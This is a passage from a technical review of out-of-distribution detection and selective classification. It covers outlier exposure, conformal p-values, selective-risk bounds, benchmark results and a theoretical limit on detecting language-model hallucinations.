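| LSUN scenes, resized | 0.4 | 59.3 | 21.2 | 79.5 |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 0.9 | 15.0 | 91.2 | 35.3 |
| Textures | 17.9 | 61.4 | 39.4 | 79.4 |
| Places | 37.9 | 64.2 | 88.8 | 80.6 |
| Average | 11.5 | 54.3 | 59.6 | 72.1 |

With miscellaneous images in the mixture, WOODS lost most of its advantage but not all of it. It still beat Energy on every collection, so these images taught it something about outliers in general. But it accepted more house numbers than Mahalanobis did without any outlier data. (The researchers also trained it for half as long in these tests, which may account for part of the drop.)

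Later work has often kept the easier design, in which the outliers in the training mixture come from the same collection as the test outliers. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) follows this design exactly, adding house numbers to the mixture when the test outliers are house numbers. In a test on images of plant diseases, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) trains WOODS on a mixture of held-out plant images and the training part of ImageNet-O, an existing outlier collection. A clinic would come closer to this design by retraining regularly on recent recordings, but the program would still encounter each new kind of outlier before it had learned to refuse it.

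### Outlier collections chosen in advance

A developer who cannot record the inputs a classifier receives in use can gather outliers elsewhere. *Outlier Exposure* trains the network to be unconfident on a large auxiliary collection that excludes ID inputs. This avoids learning from an unmarked mixture of ID inputs and outliers, but the developer must guess which outliers will occur.

If the developer chooses the collection without information about p_O, the collection is the same in all ten worlds, so the theorem still applies. A guarantee requires an assumption connecting the collection to the later outliers, such as the bound M on how much more common any input can be among those outliers than in the background.

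*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* bounds the excess cost of a selector that combines estimated label probabilities with an estimated g. The bound is four times the average, over equal numbers of ID inputs and true outliers, of the error in the label probabilities plus the error in 1/(1 + g). An unsuitable auxiliary collection can make this bound uninformative. In the clinic, suppose the label probabilities are exact, the auxiliary images all equal x_1 and the later outliers all equal x_2. The estimated g is then 0 at x_2 instead of 10, and the bound is about 2.2, which is more than the largest possible cost. A developer without true outliers cannot measure this average error.

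In tests by Katz-Samuels and colleagues, Outlier Exposure trained with the 300,000 miscellaneous images, with no ID inputs mixed in, accepted 45% of outliers on average across the five collections. That is better than WOODS did when the same images made up only 10% of a mixture (54%), but far worse than WOODS did with matching outliers (11.5%). Training outliers from a similar source do not guarantee success either. Outlier Exposure accepted 44% of the miscellaneous images when they were themselves the test outliers, perhaps because many of them closely resemble ID images, since they come from the same parent collection as CIFAR-100.

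*Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization* (Choi, Tajwar and colleagues, 2023) compared Outlier Exposure with DCM, a similar method that uses a small matching mixture. DCM lowers the network's confidence on every input in the mixture, including the ID inputs. The usual training loss raises confidence again on ID inputs but does not counteract the reduction on outliers.

The identity for p_mix/p_I describes this balance exactly. If q(x) is that ratio, K is the number of labels and γ is the weight on lowering confidence, an unrestricted network that minimises the combined loss gives its top label the probability

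[p_max(x) + γ q(x)/K]/[1 + γ q(x)],

where p_max(x) is the true probability of the most likely label. In the clinic, with ten labels, γ = 0.5 and no doubt about the ID labels, this confidence is 0.72 at an ordinary value and 0.56 at the outlier value. Because it falls both when q rises and when p_max falls, it reflects both reasons to abstain, though not through the optimal sum.

Choi and colleagues measure error as the share of ID inputs that the detector refuses when it catches 95% of outliers. With CIFAR-100 as ID data, the error rate averaged over four outlier collections was 59.4% for Outlier Exposure and between 1.3% and 2.6% for three versions of DCM. Outlier Exposure's auxiliary collection was more than 10,000 times as large as DCM's mixture, but its size did not make up for the mismatch. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee covers only outliers like those in the mixture,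 and that each new test distribution requires separate training.

Matching outliers were much less useful when they closely resembled ID inputs. In one experiment, five CIFAR-10 categories were ID and the other five supplied the outliers in both the mixture and the test data. DCM's error rate was about 67%, compared with 79% for an ordinary network's confidence. With CIFAR-100 split the same way, the rates were 67% and 69%. The mixture identity guarantees that enough data will reveal such outliers, but a few thousand images may not be enough.

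*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2020) uses several networks that also learn from an unlabelled mixture to detect these near outliers. Training stops early, so that the networks disagree on outliers but still agree on ID inputs. In the two tests by Choi and colleagues, this method did somewhat worse than DCM.

### Synthetic outliers and broad pretraining

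*Novelty Detection with GAN* (2018) addresses how a developer with only ID data could still learn from a mixture. One option is to generate the outliers. But if a program generates them from ID data, the generator and detector together form one algorithm that receives only ID data, so the theorem still applies. Synthetic outliers add an assumption about p_O, much as a reference measure does. They can help if later outliers resemble them, but can mislead the detector otherwise.

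Blanchard, Lee and Scott use artificial outliers as a fallback for mixtures that contain no real ones, where a classifier trained to tell the mixture from ID data can only guess. They add a small share of uniformly distributed artificial inputs to the mixture. If real outliers are present, they outweigh the artificial ones, and if none are, the detector learns to reject low-density inputs. As the samples grow, the artificial share should shrink quickly if the mixture contains real outliers (π > 0) but slowly if it contains none (π = 0).

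A network trained on a very broad collection of images is another source of information. The detector MCM, for example, uses a model trained on images and text together to compare each new image with the names of the ID categories. It needs no further training on labelled ID images.

Pretraining cannot help in the ten worlds, because the pretraining data are the same in all of them. It can help when the ID and outlier supports are disjoint. In the example with a million values, a pretrained model that recognised the ID values would identify the unseen values that the selector should accept. This works only if the model has learned the limits of the ID data. If it does not distinguish later outliers from ID inputs, the selector accepts them.

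Choi and colleagues compared these approaches with ImageNet as the in-distribution data. VOS and NPOS generate synthetic outliers, and KNN uses the distance to the nearest training examples. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Method | Source of outliers | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | None | 29.2 | 35.6 | 39.6 | 64.4 |
| VOS | Synthetic | 31.7 | 43.0 | 41.6 | 56.7 |
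| NPOS | Synthetic | 16.6 | 43.8 | 45.3 | 46.1 |
| MCM | None, broad pretraining | 32.1 | 39.2 | 44.9 | 58.1 |
| DCM, Energy version | Matching mixture | 0.5 | 24.5 | 30.8 | 4.3 |

NPOS did better than KNN on iNaturalist and Textures but worse on the two scene collections, which would make sense if its synthetic outliers resembled some real outliers more than others. MCM came close to methods trained on labelled ImageNet images, but it classified fewer ID images correctly (68.5%, against about 79% for the others). The matching mixture had the lowest error rate on every collection.

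### Learning to detect errors from correct statements

A related problem is detecting *hallucinations*, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (Li, Magesh and Veeravalli, 2025) treats detection as a hypothesis test and draws parallels with outlier detection. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a detector can learn to recognize hallucinations from correct statements alone.

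In their setup, the set of true statements, K, is one of a countable list of candidate sets. The detector receives the statements in K one at a time, in any order and possibly with repeats, and every statement in K eventually appears. It can also check whether the language model would produce a given statement. After each step, it guesses whether the language model ever produces anything outside K. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

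Karbasi and colleagues prove that a successful detector exists if and only if some algorithm can identify K from the same stream of true statements. Earlier work had shown that identifying K this way is impossible for most collections of candidates.

For example, suppose the statements are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and either all of them are true or only the first n are, for some unknown n. Suppose also that the language model produces all of them. An adversary repeatedly shows the detector statement 1 as a true example until the detector guesses that the model hallucinates. The detector must eventually guess this, because it would see the same examples if only statement 1 were true. The adversary then repeats statement 2 until the detector guesses this again, then statement 3, and so on. Every statement eventually appears, so all of them are true and the model never hallucinates, yet the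 detector guesses infinitely often that it does.

Detection is possible for every countable collection if the detector receives all statements, true and false, each with a correct label. The detector reports hallucinations once it finds a statement the model would produce that is labelled false. Any such statement eventually appears, and the detector never raises a false alarm when there is none.

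The parallel with outlier detection is only partial. Karbasi and colleagues set no limit on how long their detector may take, and the detector evaluates the language model as a whole instead of deciding which statements to refuse. Their labelled stream also eventually includes every false statement, whereas a collection of outliers may never include the kind a classifier later receives.

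## What detectors trained on in-distribution data can promise, and what they achieve

A developer who has only ID data and assumes nothing about outliers can still get guarantees weaker than near-optimality. Simple procedures can guarantee limits on tpr and selective risk, which are averages over ID inputs. No such procedure exists for the outlier acceptance rate, so researchers know about it mostly from benchmarks.

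### A limit on wrongly refused inputs

A detector gives each input a score. Let high scores mean that the input looks like ID data. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn any such score into a test with a known rate of false alarms. The developer trains the score on one part of the ID data and sets aside n further ID inputs for calibration. The *conformal p-value* of a new input x is

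u(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score no higher than x)/(n + 1).

If x is ID, its score and the n calibration scores are n + 1 independent draws from one distribution. Without ties, x is equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the lowest score) to n + 1, and u(x) is that rank divided by n + 1. A selector that refuses x when u(x) ≤ 1 − t therefore refuses an ID input with probability at most 1 − t, so its tpr is at least t. Ties only make refusals rarer. The argument holds for any score and any p_I.

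With 99 calibration inputs and t = 0.95, the selector refuses x if at most four calibration inputs score at or below x. This means x has one of the five lowest ranks out of 100, which happens to an ID input with probability exactly 5%.

That 5% is an average over all possible calibration samples. The share of ID inputs refused varies from sample to sample, following a beta distribution, here Beta(5, 95), with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. For about one in 20 samples, the selector refuses more than 9% of ID inputs. With 1,999 calibration inputs, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points. Bates and colleagues also show how to raise the p-values so that the limit holds for at least a chosen share of calibration samples. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a share of 90%, one version of this correction raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038.

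When outliers are rare, most refusals can be false alarms. If a hospital tests 1,000 scans of which 10 are outliers, a detector set at the 5% level refuses about 50 ID scans, so about five in six refusals are false alarms even if it catches every outlier. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits this share. To keep it to at most 10% on average, the procedure finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest of the m p-values is at most 0.1k/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that this works for conformal p-values, although they all depend on the same calibration sample. But the calibration sample must be large. With 99 calibration inputs, no p-value is below 0.01, and 0.1k/m reaches 0.01 only when k is 100, so the procedure flags either nothing or at least 100 of the 1,000 scans. With 9,999, it could flag all ten outliers if they scored below every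 calibration input.

The calculation requires *exchangeability*, meaning that calibration inputs and new ID inputs are equally likely to arrive in any order (restated in *ConfHit*, 2026). If the hospital buys a different scanner, its ordinary scans may no longer meet this condition.

None of this limits how many outliers a detector accepts. A random score also gives valid p-values, and at t = 0.95 it accepts 95% of outliers. In the direct proof, a selector that always refuses x_3 refuses exactly 10% of ID inputs in all ten worlds, but it accepts every outlier in nine of them. Readers can miss this because Bates and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of ID inputs refused, which is 1 − tpr here.

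### A limit on errors among accepted inputs

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) guarantees a limit on selective risk, the error rate on accepted inputs. Its algorithm takes a trained classifier, a confidence score and a fresh labelled ID sample, and looks for the threshold that accepts the most inputs while keeping selective risk below a target.

Suppose that at some threshold the selector accepts M of the examples and the classifier mislabels e of them. The upper limit b on the selective risk is the solution of

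Σ_{j=0}^{e} (M choose j) b^j (1 − b)^(M−j) = δ.

The left-hand side is the probability of at most e errors in M answers if the true error rate is b. If the true rate were higher than b, the probability of at most e errors would be below δ. With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)^M = δ, so for M = 1,000 and δ = 0.001 the limit b is 0.69%.

The algorithm searches by repeated halving, so it tests 13 thresholds for 5,000 examples and divides δ among them. This raises the limit in the example to 0.94%. The published proof treats the 13 thresholds as fixed in advance, but later thresholds depend on the errors at earlier ones. Dividing δ among all 5,000 possible thresholds avoids this problem and gives a limit of about 1.5%.

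On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifier mislabelled 6.5% of images when it answered every time. With a target error of 1% and δ = 0.001, the selector accepted 78.6% of test images, and the classifier mislabelled 0.92% of those. On ImageNet, they report that the selector accepted almost 60% of images with a guaranteed error of 2%, where an answer counts as right if the correct label is among the network's top five.

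These figures are for test images from the same distribution as the sample. Suppose a classifier accepts 60% of ID inputs, with a guaranteed error of 2% on the ID inputs it accepts, and 100 of the next 1,000 inputs are outliers. It answers 540 ID inputs, about 11 of them wrongly. If it also answers all the outliers, 111 of its 640 answers (17%) are either wrong or given to outliers. The guarantee still holds because it covers only ID inputs.

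### When a one-sided guarantee is useful

A limit on wrongly refused inputs is useful when those refusals are the main drawback of adding a detector. A classifier with no detector answers every outlier. Adding a detector with a tpr of 95% refuses 5% of ID inputs and cannot increase the number of outliers answered. How much it reduces that number depends on the score, and the guarantee does not cover this.

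The limit also makes an unusually high refusal rate informative. If a selector with a tpr of 95% refuses 12% of the inputs in use, the earlier lower bound on π shows that at least 7% of those inputs are outliers, unless the ID inputs themselves have changed. A refusal rate of 5% does not show that outliers are absent, because the rate would be the same if the selector also accepted 95% of outliers. A hospital can therefore use such a detector to decide when to investigate, but not to establish that no new disease has appeared. The guarantee does not limit how often the detector accepts outliers, which is the main risk when one accepted outlier could do serious harm and nobody checks the answers.

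### Scores from a trained classifier

Most detectors in recent benchmarks are *post-hoc*, meaning that they compute a score from an already trained classifier without retraining it. A typical network first converts an input into a list of internal features. From these it computes one raw output, or *logit*, for each of the K labels. It then converts the logits f_1, …, f_K into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives label k the probability e^(f_k)/(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)). Three common scores are

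- *maximum softmax probability* (MSP), the probability of the top label;
- *energy*, usually computed as log(e^(f_1) + … + e^(f_K)), up to sign;
- *nearest-neighbour distance*, the distance from the input's features to those of its k-th nearest training example, where a small distance means that the input looks ID.

Under 0–1 loss, 1 − MSP estimates the conditional risk r(x), so a threshold on MSP is Chow's rule and does not use g. Energy also depends on the overall size of the logits. Logits of 10, 2 and 2 give the same MSP as logits of 5, −3 and −3, 0.999, but their energy scores are 10 and 5. If outliers tend to produce smaller logits, energy can detect some that MSP misses. Nearest-neighbour distance resembles the rule that accepts balls around examples, but it measures distance between learned features, and inputs that were originally separated may not be separated in those features.

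Other methods modify the features before computing a score. For example, ReAct clips unusually high values, and ASH removes some values and rescales the rest.

### Results for near and far outliers

Researchers usually measure these detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random ID input scores as more ID-like than a random outlier. Guessing gives 50%. A detector can have an AUROC well above that and still accept many outliers. If the scores of ID inputs and outliers follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 76% accepts 74% of outliers at a tpr of 95%, and one with an AUROC of 96% accepts about 20%.

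*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods under the same rules. For CIFAR-10, the near outliers were small photographs of objects from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far outliers were digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, the near outliers came from SSB-hard and NINCO, a set of 5,879 hand-picked images, and the far outliers came from iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The table gives average AUROC in per cent for six post-hoc methods.

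| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| ReAct | 87.1 | 90.4 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No method was best throughout. ASH scored highest of the six on ImageNet and lowest on CIFAR-10. Near outliers were harder to detect in every row, but for ImageNet this is partly true by definition. Its 1,000 categories are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not rank the collections by how similar their content was, so they called a collection near if detectors did poorly on it. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same collections and split.

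Newer methods show a similar gap. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model pretrained on images and text, so it is not limited to ID data. It reports an AUROC of 84% on NINCO, against 94% on OpenImage-O and 97% on Textures. But in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), most methods did better on near outliers than on far ones, and different methods suited each kind.

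In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) examined how the classifier affects outlier detection. They applied 21 post-hoc detectors to 56 networks that had the same architecture but were trained on ImageNet in different ways, and tested them on eight outlier collections in four categories. The category of outlier explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The interaction between detector and network explained another 21%, meaning that a detector could work well with one network and poorly with another. Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard network, and then fell slightly.

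Krumpl and colleagues also separated the ID images that the network classified correctly from those it misclassified. GRAM, in the last row, uses statistics of features from many network layers.

| Detector | Correctly classified ID images against outliers | Misclassified ID images against outliers | Correctly classified against misclassified ID images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7 | 67.7 | 84.8 |
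| Nearest neighbours | 89.1 | 84.0 | 63.2 |
| GRAM | 89.7 | 89.7 | 50.0 |

GRAM's consistency is an advantage for outlier detection alone. In the SCOD problem, the selector should refuse misclassified ID images as well as outliers, so MSP's tendency to confuse the two does little harm. GRAM cannot distinguish correct predictions from incorrect ones at all. The detector that ranks highest on outlier detection can therefore be the wrong choice for a selective classifier, which fits Franc and colleagues' finding that existing single-score detectors are not optimal for the joint task.

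Detectors also refuse many familiar objects when they appear in new conditions. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected ImageNet images to the ID test set, the AUROC of MSP fell from 76% to 61% for near outliers and from 85% to 72% for far ones. A conformal test calibrated only on the original images would not limit how often it refuses the added ones.

### Where classifier scores fail

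Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that such failures follow from what the scores measure. Logit-based scores measure whether the network is unsure which ID label to assign, and feature-based scores measure whether the features are unusual. Neither measures whether the input came from another distribution.

In one experiment they trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and used dogs as outliers. The task didn't require learning what distinguishes cats from dogs, and the network's features for the two overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 54%. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers, detectors using logit-based scores accepted more than 60% of outliers on average at a true positive rate of 95%.

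The problem also occurs with text. Li and colleagues trained a language model on MultiNLI, where the task is to say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of MultiNLI inputs, more than 95% of inputs from a second dataset, SNLI, and more than 92% from a third, QNLI, were also accepted based on uncertainty scores. Random acceptance at the same rate would have let through 95% of each. The SNLI result is less worrying because SNLI uses the same three labels, so the model's answers there may be right. The task in QNLI is to say whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, so its inputs are closer to outliers without a correct label.

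### Why detectors often succeed anyway

One explanation is that benchmarks contain mostly easy outliers. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) lists CIFAR-10 against house numbers among the usual pairings, and notes that evaluation needs outliers representative of those the model could meet in the real world. According to Zhang and colleagues, most outlier collections in the literature belong in their far category, and some resized collections contain artefacts that make detection trivial. Benchmarks also limit overlap with in-distribution data. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images because their content overlapped with CIFAR categories. Krumpl and colleagues define outliers as inputs outside the support of p_I, which excludes the ten worlds of the direct proof.

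In Krumpl and colleagues' study, the same detectors on the same networks did much better on some kinds of outliers than on others, which supports this explanation. But easy outliers cannot be the whole explanation, because MSP still averaged 76%, well above chance, on SSB-hard and NINCO, the near collections for ImageNet.

A second explanation is that training a classifier separates outliers from ID inputs as a by-product. To distinguish 1,000 categories, a network must learn many features, and some also distinguish categories outside the list. Garov and Chaudhuri cite ImageNet and the outlier collection ImageNet-O as an example of geometric separation, although *DAVIS* (2026) classifies ImageNet-O as a near collection.

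Li and colleagues tested how much information the features contain. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both in-distribution images and outliers, whereas an ordinary detector has no outliers to train on. The researchers treated the classifier's remaining error as irreducible, which is too strong because a non-linear classifier might do better. On ImageNet-OOD, a difficult collection, this error was still above 5% with the largest pretrained network they tried. The best ordinary detector did considerably worse than the linear classifier, so the features contained information that detectors did not use.

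Much of that gap came from irrelevant features. When the researchers used real outliers to pick the most useful directions in feature space, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network, the 32 directions that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. This is a practical form of the difficulty behind the theorem. A network may learn suitable features from ID data, but we cannot tell from those data which features will help detect the next outliers.

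How a network is trained also affects the separation. Adding AugMix, which trains on randomly altered copies of images, raised ASH's AUROC on near ImageNet outliers from 78% to 82%. MixUp blends training images, and CutMix splices them together. Both can increase accuracy but compress the feature space, which Krumpl and colleagues found makes ID inputs and outliers overlap more.

The third explanation is tuning, because Zhang and colleagues name several earlier studies that chose a detector's settings using the test outliers. In their own benchmark, they tuned on separate validation outliers, but for ImageNet these came from OpenImage-O, which also supplied one of the five test collections. ODIN, whose original study had tuned on test data, scored 74.8% on near ImageNet outliers in the benchmark, slightly less than MSP. Zhang and colleagues did not also run ODIN with settings tuned on the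 test outliers, so the benchmark does not measure how much it had gained from that tuning.

Researchers can also tune detectors by choosing which methods to develop and publish. Krumpl and colleagues found that ReAct, ASH and SCALE performed at or near their best with the standard ImageNet network, on which researchers had probably developed them. *DAVIS* does not set its parameters on held-out outliers, but it reports results on the familiar collections, where researchers already know how other methods perform.

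MSP has no settings to adjust and dates from 2016, before SSB-hard, NINCO and OpenImage-O existed, so tuning cannot explain why it does better than chance on them. Its results must come from the outliers and the learned features. Tuning may account for part of the lead that newer detectors have over MSP.

### Is the theorem too pessimistic?

Garov and Chaudhuri call most of the existing theory "highly pessimistic" because detectors work reasonably well in practice. The theorem's standard is strict because it covers outlier sources that a developer may never meet. A detector that catches 80% of far outliers can be useful even if it is nowhere near optimal for some other source. Fang and colleagues say that some conditions of their impossibility theorems may not hold in practice, but they still conclude that nobody should expect a detector that works in every case.

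Requiring a selector only to beat chance, rather than to be near-optimal, does not remove the difficulty, because a selector that beats random acceptance on one outlier distribution does worse than random on another. Detectors do worse than chance on ordinary benchmarks as well as in constructed examples. With a 200-category version of ImageNet as the in-distribution data, the detector RankFeat had an average AUROC of 38% on the far outliers, so reversing its ranking would have worked better.

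Li and colleagues blame the methods rather than the task. A network that has learned only to distinguish cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck, even though dogs clearly differ from both. They recommend methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. By Bayes' rule, however, this probability depends on how common the input is among outliers, which ID data does not show. People find the dog easy to recognise partly because they have seen dogs. A better objective could use such knowledge but could not extract it from pictures of cars and trucks.

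Collecting more ID data doesn't help either. Some detectors measure *epistemic uncertainty*, the uncertainty about a model's parameters that comes from limited data. As the ID sample grows, this uncertainty shrinks towards zero, even though outliers still exist. In Li and colleagues' experiment with three classes, one such detector became worse as they added training data.

Benchmark results would support a guarantee if future outlier sources were like random draws from the same population as the benchmark collections. Suppose a developer chooses a selector without looking at its results on five collections, then measures its fpr on each exactly. If the next source is exchangeable with those five, then by the ranking argument behind conformal p-values, the probability that the selector's fpr is higher on it than on any of the five is at most 1/6. The developer would need 19 collections to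 reduce this bound to 5%.

Image benchmarks do not satisfy this condition, since researchers chose the collections for convenience and have developed detectors on them for years. Some applications may come closer. Foreign objects on a food-sorting line may be of similar kinds from month to month, so a detector's record on past objects is some evidence of how it will do on future ones. A hospital trying to detect an unknown disease has much less reason to expect scans of it to resemble any collection on which the detector did well.
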